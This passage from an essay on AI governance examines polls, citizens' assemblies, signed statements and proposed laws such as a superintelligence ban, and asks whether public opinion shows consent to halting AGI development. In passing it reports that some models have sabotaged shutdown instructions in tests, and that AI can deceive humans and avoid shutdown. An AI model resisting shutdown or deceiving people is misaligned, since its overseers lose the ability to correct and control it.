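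The *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), run by the AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, gave its members more freedom to choose their subject. The organisers wrote to 7,000 people in French-speaking Switzerland, and 734 replied. Of those, 177 were willing and able to attend, and 40 took part over four days in November 2025. The members chose five issues and approved 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, lasting public funding for AI research, a label for work made by humans, and a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses.

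The assembly's members also thought that AI might be developing too fast for politics to keep up, and wanted to limit how far AI systems can make decisions on their own. None of their 20 proposals was for a halt. This is weak evidence that informed citizens don't want one, because the members were advising Swiss authorities, who can't stop AGI. The opening sessions covered how AI works, the resources it needs, Swiss projects, data security and regulation, and extinction is not on the list of topics. The 40 members might have asked for something else after a different introduction.

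On average, members ended with a more favourable opinion of AI than they began with. Other deliberations have had similar results. Arnesen, Tai and Serban, in *Deliberation and AI Optimism*, note earlier findings that deliberative polling can make people more optimistic about AI. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises a controlled experiment in which people who learned about specific uses of AI in public decisions became more supportive of them.

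An event at Harvard in March 2026 had the opposite effect. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the danger of extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections such as that systems trained on human writing may better understand human values, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after, and 89 of the about 180 attendees answered both times. Their average estimate of the risk from AI, if companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

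The people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The hour of discussion created a difference between people with different levels of knowledge. Their estimates were similar before the event, but afterwards those who had known less tended to give higher ones.

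Neither event shows what a typical person would think. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title, and some may have felt they ought to sound worried afterwards. The Swiss members rated their opinion of AI in general, while the Americans estimated the danger of extinction, and somebody could consistently like AI more and fear extinction more. But the events resemble the two briefings for Ruth, the bus driver, in that people who heard first from an AI centre came to like AI more, while people who heard first from a leading critic of AI became more afraid of it.

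The Swiss members also rated the organisers as very neutral, giving EPFL an average of 9.8 out of 11. They were probably right that nobody was trying to manipulate them. But someone who has never heard the argument for extinction risk can't notice that a speaker has left it out, so the high score doesn't show that a different briefing would have led to the same result.

Briefings don't always change people's minds. At Harvard, 61% gave the same answer before and after hearing a professional advocate. Together with the eight-week exchange of 2023, this suggests that people with settled opinions tend to keep them, while newcomers to the subject are more likely to follow the first good case they hear. An actor who appeals to humanity's hypothetical agreement depends heavily on the newcomers, because most of humanity has never studied AGI.

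Landemore and Tang want a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity, independent of governments and AI companies, to help set the pace of AI development. They compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each is tempted to chase a hare because he fears that the others will leave. On this view, a government may refuse a halt today only because it doubts that its rivals would stop. If an independent body could verify that they had stopped, many of the governments that now refuse might agree without changing their minds about the risk.

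In a stag hunt, though, every hunter prefers the stag if he can count on the others. Not everyone in the dispute about AGI would prefer a halt on those terms. A dying patient who hopes AGI will bring a cure might prefer the race even if every country had agreed to stop, and so might a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary.

A worldwide assembly would also need careful recruitment. Peace Magazine's *The Magic Elixer of Democracy* mentions a small group of volunteers who met to discuss extinction from AI and realised that they could not speak for the public. Random selection would make an assembly more representative, but the choice of briefing could still sway its vote. To test this, organisers could hold several assemblies at once and assign people to them at random. Some would begin with the case for danger, others with the diseases AI might cure, and all would hear both before voting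 on the same proposal for a halt. If every assembly supported it, that would be good evidence that most people like the participants would agree once informed. If the results varied with the order of the briefings, that would show that many participants' votes depended on which case they heard first.

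## What people tell pollsters and what they have signed or proposed

Pollsters can't brief people for four days, as a citizens' assembly can, but they question thousands of people instead of dozens. In several recent American polls, between 60% and 70% of respondents gave an answer that a supporter of a halt could quote, but the questions differed, and some had little to do with a halt.

### "Never", "not until it is safe" and "too fast"

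*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of American adults by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence. In the survey, 64% thought that nobody should develop "superhuman AI" until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

These people agree about what should happen next year but not about the long term. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the full report by the polling firm Bryson Gillette, shows that 30% of adults said never to superhuman AI. The other 34% or so would accept it once it was safe, so a permanent ban would go against their wishes too. The survey also covered "expert-level AI", which does as well as skilled people at a wide range of tasks and is therefore close to AGI. Only 17% said never to that, and 40% said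 not until it is safe.

Respondents who said "not until it is safe" haven't said what would convince them. One might be satisfied if a system passed a year of tests, while another would want something closer to a mathematical proof. They gave the same answer, but they would disagree as soon as a company published good test results.

In September 2026, the polling firm Data for Progress asked likely voters about a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a regulator had set rules. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68% supported the bill, including 72% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it.

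It is odd that 68% would support a permanent ban less than a year after only 30% said "never". People may have become more worried in between. But the bill combines the ban with a pause, and a voter who wants only the pause might accept both. The bill's supporters also describe superintelligence as something humans can't control, so a voter who would welcome a controllable superintelligence may not have realised that the bill could forbid that too.

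Later that month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarized its poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This doesn't contradict the Data for Progress result. Someone who would rather slow development than stop it can still prefer a pause to the current pace, and will say yes to a pause if it is the only alternative offered.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked adults whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace, and 64% said too fast (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). This is weak evidence about support for a halt, since people can want AI to slow down without wanting it to stop. People also have different reasons for saying it is too fast. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote a truck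 driver in Minnesota whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. A halt on AGI might not help him, because a self-driving truck doesn't need general intelligence.

The answer at least seems stable. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports 63% for February, seven months earlier.

| Poll | When | Sample (US) | Main result |
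|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | 64% say never, or not until safe, to superhuman AI |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | Adults | 63% say AI is advancing too quickly |
| Data for Progress | September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | 68% support a pause joined to a permanent ban |
| CBS News | September 2026 | Americans | Slow development, but don't stop it |
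| AP-NORC | September 2026 | 2,140 adults | 64% say AI is developing too fast |

Research centres with no position on a halt get similar percentages to a group that campaigns for one, so there is no sign that the sponsors rigged their samples. But sponsors also choose the questions, which greatly affects the results.

### A ban against no rules, and a ban against strict rules

The best evidence on this is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which describes a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters from online panels. The pollsters made people choose between two policies at a time instead of asking whether they supported a ban. One option was a temporary ban that would stop anyone from building systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Another was a set of standards that required companies to build in safeguards against extreme risks.

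| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory standards or temporary ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Sixty-three percent of voters chose the ban when the alternative was no regulation, but 21% chose it when the alternative was mandatory standards. The same people answered both questions, with no time in between to change their minds about AI. We should expect this gap if the question "would people accept a halt?" is underspecified until it includes what would happen without one.

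Among these three options, though, the majority in this sample has a definite preference, which is for mandatory standards rather than a halt. Mandatory standards beat both the ban and no regulation, and the ban beat no regulation, so voters' preferences did not form a cycle like that of the three friends who couldn't settle on a dinner.

A supporter of a halt can reasonably reply that the standards voters chose would have to prevent people from using AI to make bioweapons and prevent AI from evading human control. If nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, no company could meet the second requirement. The option voters chose would then be unavailable, and properly enforcing the standards would stop companies from building superintelligence. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it.

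That 82% is probably too high, because people tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them. But this tendency can't explain all of the support. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports a 2023 American survey in which researchers reversed the wording of a question about slowing AI down, and 65.9% still supported a slowdown.

The AI Policy Institute found the same pattern with data centres. When a local data centre came with no rules on AI, 57% of respondents preferred to ban it and 21% to allow it. When it came with safety rules and protection for workers, 38% preferred to ban it and 47% to allow it. Many of those who chose a ban seem to have been objecting to the lack of rules.

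### Whether the people who want a halt are better informed

The claim is that humanity would agree to a halt if people were informed, so it matters whether those who know more about AI are more likely to support one. Bryson Gillette tested this by giving people a list of things and asking which AI can already do. Of those who scored highest, 72% said "never" or "not until it is safe" about superhuman AI, compared with 49% of those who scored lowest.

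This is some of the best polling evidence for hypothetical consent to a halt, but it has two weaknesses. The list included deceiving humans and acting to avoid being shut down, and fewer than half of adults knew AI can already do these things. So people who had heard alarming news about AI scored better. The high scorers were also older and more educated than average, and might have been more cautious anyway.

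Self-reported knowledge shows the opposite pattern. Of the people who rated their own knowledge of AI as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development, as did 52% of those who work in AI or machine learning. A quiz may be a better test of knowledge than self-assessment, but people who train AI models for a living presumably know things the quiz didn't cover. Their salaries may also depend on the work continuing.

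Even the AI workers' answers are hard to interpret. Their most popular approach was "heavily regulated" development, which must have had more than 52% support, so at least a few of them supported both heavy regulation and no restrictions. People can approve of incompatible policies when pollsters ask about each one separately.

People's opinions also don't match the interests they have in the formal models. In Nick Bostrom's model, old people should want superintelligence sooner than young people. But in the AI Policy Institute's survey, 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Charles Jones's model implies that poorer people should accept more risk in return for growth. Yet in the Future of Life Institute's survey, an immediate pause was the second most popular approach in households earning less than $50,000 and wasn't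 in the top three in richer ones, perhaps because poorer people doubt that they would get a share of the growth. An actor therefore can't work out what people would agree to just from what they stand to gain or lose.

### China, India and the people nobody has asked

Americans are about 4% of humanity, and there is much less evidence about how anyone else would vote on a halt. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Within a week, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence in Beijing had surveyed 566 people from most of China's provinces about the proposal. According to its *Voices from China on "Pause Giant AI Experiments"* (2023), 27% supported the pause, another 6% wanted to pause all large models, 31% opposed a pause, and 30% thought it would have no effect.

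Americans seemed much keener on the same letter than the Chinese students in the Jamestown Foundation's survey were. The foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* cites a YouGov poll in which 58–61% of Americans supported a pause, depending on the wording. Part of the difference may come from the answer options. The survey in China had a separate answer for people who thought a pause was a nice idea that would never work, while Americans who held that view might well have told YouGov that they supported a pause.

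Small changes in the question matter too. When Rethink Priorities repeated YouGov's question, it told Americans that "some" technology leaders, rather than more than 1,000, had signed the letter. It estimated support at 51%, lower than YouGov's estimate. If the wording caused most of that drop, several per cent of the public will accept or refuse a pause depending on how popular they think it already is.

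The Beijing survey wasn't representative. It reached people online, and 92% had already heard of large AI models at a time when many people had not. But as in the AI Policy Institute's survey, respondents favored strict rules far more than a halt. A third wanted a pause, while 91% wanted to make rules on ethics and safety compulsory for every large model that serves the public.

MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects warnings from prominent Chinese experts. One of them, Yi Zeng, told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, and he signed the pause letter. Zeng also helped to run the Beijing survey, in which two-thirds of respondents did not support a pause. His signature is good evidence that some leading Chinese scientists take the danger seriously, but not of what other people in China would accept.

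The broadest comparison comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States pairs of imaginary regulations and asked which they preferred. The regulations differed at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People's choices show how much each feature matters to them without their being asked about it directly.

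Overall, people chose safety-first regulations 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones. The preference was modest in India, and in China it was too weak to rule out chance. People in five of the countries preferred international rules to national ones. The exceptions were the two countries most needed for a treaty on AGI. People in the United States showed no clear preference, and people in China preferred national rules.

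Most people in poorer countries may not have an opinion to report. Pew Research Center (2025) found that only 14% of adults in India and 12% in Kenya had heard a lot about AI. It also found that 89% of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44% of Americans and 22% of Greeks. An Indian farmer who trusts his government and has barely heard of AI hasn't agreed to a halt. If his government later decided on one, he might go along with it because he trusts the government, without having weighed the risk of extinction.

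Pollsters can reach people who aren't online, as Pew Research Center did by interviewing people in India face to face for *How People Around the World View AI* (2025). But that survey left out China and did not ask about a halt. Social Europe's *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* discusses another large survey, which covered nearly 14,000 people, but only in the United States, Britain and seven other European countries. None of these polls gives a representative picture of what people in China or India think about a halt, and none surveyed children or anyone in Russia, Pakistan or Bangladesh.

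### What the signed and proposed texts would stop

People who sign a statement choose to put their names to particular words, which poll respondents don't do. But the statements differ from one another in wording as much as the poll questions do.

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence development until it has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. This is very close to the position of the 34% who told pollsters "not until it is safe". The statement doesn't say whether imposing the prohibition also requires public support.

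MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, is far more detailed. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and forbid research that leads towards superintelligence. Inspectors would track AI chips and check what people use them for. The halt would last until development could continue safely.

The bill in the Data for Progress poll is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, a new federal agency would monitor advanced systems, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".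 Abroad, the United States would have to rely on diplomacy and export controls, so the Act alone would not be a decisive halt.

Its definition of what to ban is wider than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because it covers both systems that surpass human intelligence and systems that can subvert shutdown commands. The AI Policy Institute notes that some leading models have already sabotaged shutdown instructions in controlled tests. Read literally, the permanent ban might therefore apply to systems people use today, and some of the 68% might not have supported it if they had known that.

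AI company employees and leaders have proposed milder measures. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, which would make a slowdown possible without starting one. Dario Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed a law that would let the government block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

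Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI suggested that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only when they can show adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

| Proposal | What would stop | For whom | Until when | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Everyone | Scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | Not specified |
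| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Countries that join | Development can continue safely, perhaps after decades | A coalition led by the US and China |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence, and advanced AI development for a time | Anyone under US law | Permanent for superintelligence; otherwise until a regulator has set rules | A new US agency |
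| Amodei's plan | Training that the government considers too risky | Leading AI companies | Case by case, with a short wait between generations | The government |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Systems above an agreed level of ability | Companies that join | Companies show adequate safeguards | The companies, by agreement |

A person could support every proposal in the table but would be agreeing to something different each time. Amodei's plan might delay AGI by a few months and the draft treaty by a generation, so the dying patient who hopes for a cure could accept the plan but not the treaty.

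Some AI companies once went further than their leaders do now. According to Sanders's office, Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 that they would stop development if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely, and Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. These commitments are the closest thing to actual consent from the people a halt would stop. They are also closer to consent than anything in Dworkin's poker example, where the player never agreed in advance to throw in the hand. But each company promised to stop its own work when it judged that its own safeguards had failed. A company that breaks such a promise deserves criticism, and perhaps a lawsuit, but it hasn't given a rival or a foreign government permission to burn its GPUs.

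### Governments and researchers who reject a halt

The US government is the most powerful opponent of a slowdown. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Donald Trump has resisted slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage. In the AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of US adults said it was very or extremely important for the government to compete with China on AI.

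Trump's objection is to stopping alone, so a treaty that reliably bound China might answer it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that a moratorium serves a state's interests once the state thinks losing control of AI would be harmful enough, and that expert statements and polls suggest this perceived harm is growing. But a government that expects to stay in control would want to win the race even if its rivals offered to stop.

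Other opponents would reject a halt even if everyone joined. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that restrictions on who can develop AI are very hard to enforce. They also think such restrictions would concentrate AI in a few hands, where a single failure could do more harm, so a halt would make people less safe. They think societies should make themselves more resilient instead.

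In the Beijing survey, 46% of the people who worked on large models opposed the six-month pause. Among respondents who opposed it or thought it would fail, some thought the benefits of AI outweigh the drawbacks, or that people should govern AI while continuing to develop it. Some thought nobody would really stop. Others thought large models were overrated and would never have the abilities people feared.

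Some of these reasons depend on facts that later events could settle. Progress since 2023 has been evidence against the view that large models are overrated, and people who held that view might now answer differently. But someone who opposes a halt because nobody would comply, or because it would concentrate power, can accept every alarming fact about AI and still oppose it, so an actor who assumes that all opponents are uninformed will miscount them.

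### Whether agreement shrinks as proposals become more exact

The polls don't clearly show that support falls as a proposal becomes more detailed, even though each detail gives somebody a new reason to object. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is much more specific than the Future of Life Institute's general question, yet its support was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 64%. The two polls were taken almost a year apart among different groups, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that support disappears once a bill is drafted.

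A detail can also win people over. Someone who opposes a pause because China would race ahead might support a treaty that binds China too. Someone else might reject a permanent halt but accept one that ends after ten years.

In the polls, support for a ban falls much more sharply when people can choose something else. Voters polled by the AI Policy Institute abandoned the ban because they were offered strict standards instead, not because they learned more about it. For a supporter of a halt who wants to know whether the public agrees with her, what her opponents will propose therefore matters more than the wording of her own proposal.

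Agreement does seem to shrink with detail among the people who have to carry out a slowdown. In September 2026, Altman quickly backed Amodei's call for slower progress. By the end of November, Amodei was proposing a law, and Altman and Brockman were proposing an agreement between companies. They suggested using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, to measure how far AI exceeds people. Within a week, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued against relying on the measure. He thinks it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards training by reward instead of by predicting text.

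Companies that agree to stop at a certain score could keep the agreement without slowing down, by making their models more capable in ways the score doesn't capture. Kaplan's objection is therefore not a pretext for refusing to slow down, but it shows how two companies that both want to slow down can fail to agree on what slowing down means.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* avoids this problem by being short. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, who have advised opposing presidents, both signed it. The statement names no agency, no limit on computing power and no penalty, so they didn't have to agree on any of those. We can't infer that both would sign MIRI's draft treaty, in which foreign inspectors would visit American data centres.

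### Why public support does not give one actor permission

The people who answered these polls expressed a wish, but they didn't authorise anyone to act on it, and they had no idea that anyone would treat their answers as permission. Similarly, if a woman tells a pollster that she would like her street repainted, a painter who reads the results can't paint her house and send her the bill. Those who signed a statement went further by calling for a prohibition, but they didn't authorise anybody in particular to impose one.

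Most of the questions were also about what governments should require. A voter can support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act because Congress would have to pass it, courts would interpret it, and a later Congress could repeal it. That voter has not agreed to let someone without legal authority impose the same ban.

When the Future of Life Institute's survey asked who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, people favoured international scientific organisations and national regulators. The survey did not list a single actor that answers to no one as an option, and it is doubtful that many people would have chosen it. People are wary even of actors with a legal claim to decide. According to Labow, 31% of American adults approve of how Trump is dealing with AI, and 39% trust neither party to handle it well. The US president is one of the few people who could attempt a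 decisive halt, but many Americans who want slower AI would not want him to impose it.

The polls also found opposition, including from a quarter of the voters in the Data for Progress poll, who opposed the bill. A majority can bind a minority, if at all, because they share a fair procedure for making decisions. A poll of 1,300 Americans isn't such a procedure for Americans, and even less so for the other 96% of humanity.

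The polls are still evidence of what humanity would accept, just as an unconscious patient's earlier remarks about surgery are evidence of what she would want, even though she never meant them as consent. If most people already want a halt, imposing one on them is less presumptuous than imposing it on people who would be appalled. Under Bostrom and colleagues' rule, an actor should go ahead only if she expects a majority to approve. Applying that rule requires some evidence of what majorities think, and polls are better than guessing.

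The polls are also strong evidence that people oppose the way companies develop AI now. Only 5% of Americans in the Future of Life Institute's survey wanted companies to develop superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and only 8% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's poll preferred no regulation to mandatory standards. People in all seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed strongly supported regulating AI. The case that humanity would agree to an unrestricted race is therefore much weaker than the case that it would agree to a halt.

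The strongest argument from the polls for a halt is that the American voters surveyed chose a ban over no regulation by 63% to 17%. If binding standards are impossible to meet, or governments will never adopt them, a ban and no regulation are the only options left. An opponent can answer that standards are possible, and that the same voters preferred them to a ban by 66% to 21%. Both sides can accept these figures and still disagree about whether binding standards are an available option.
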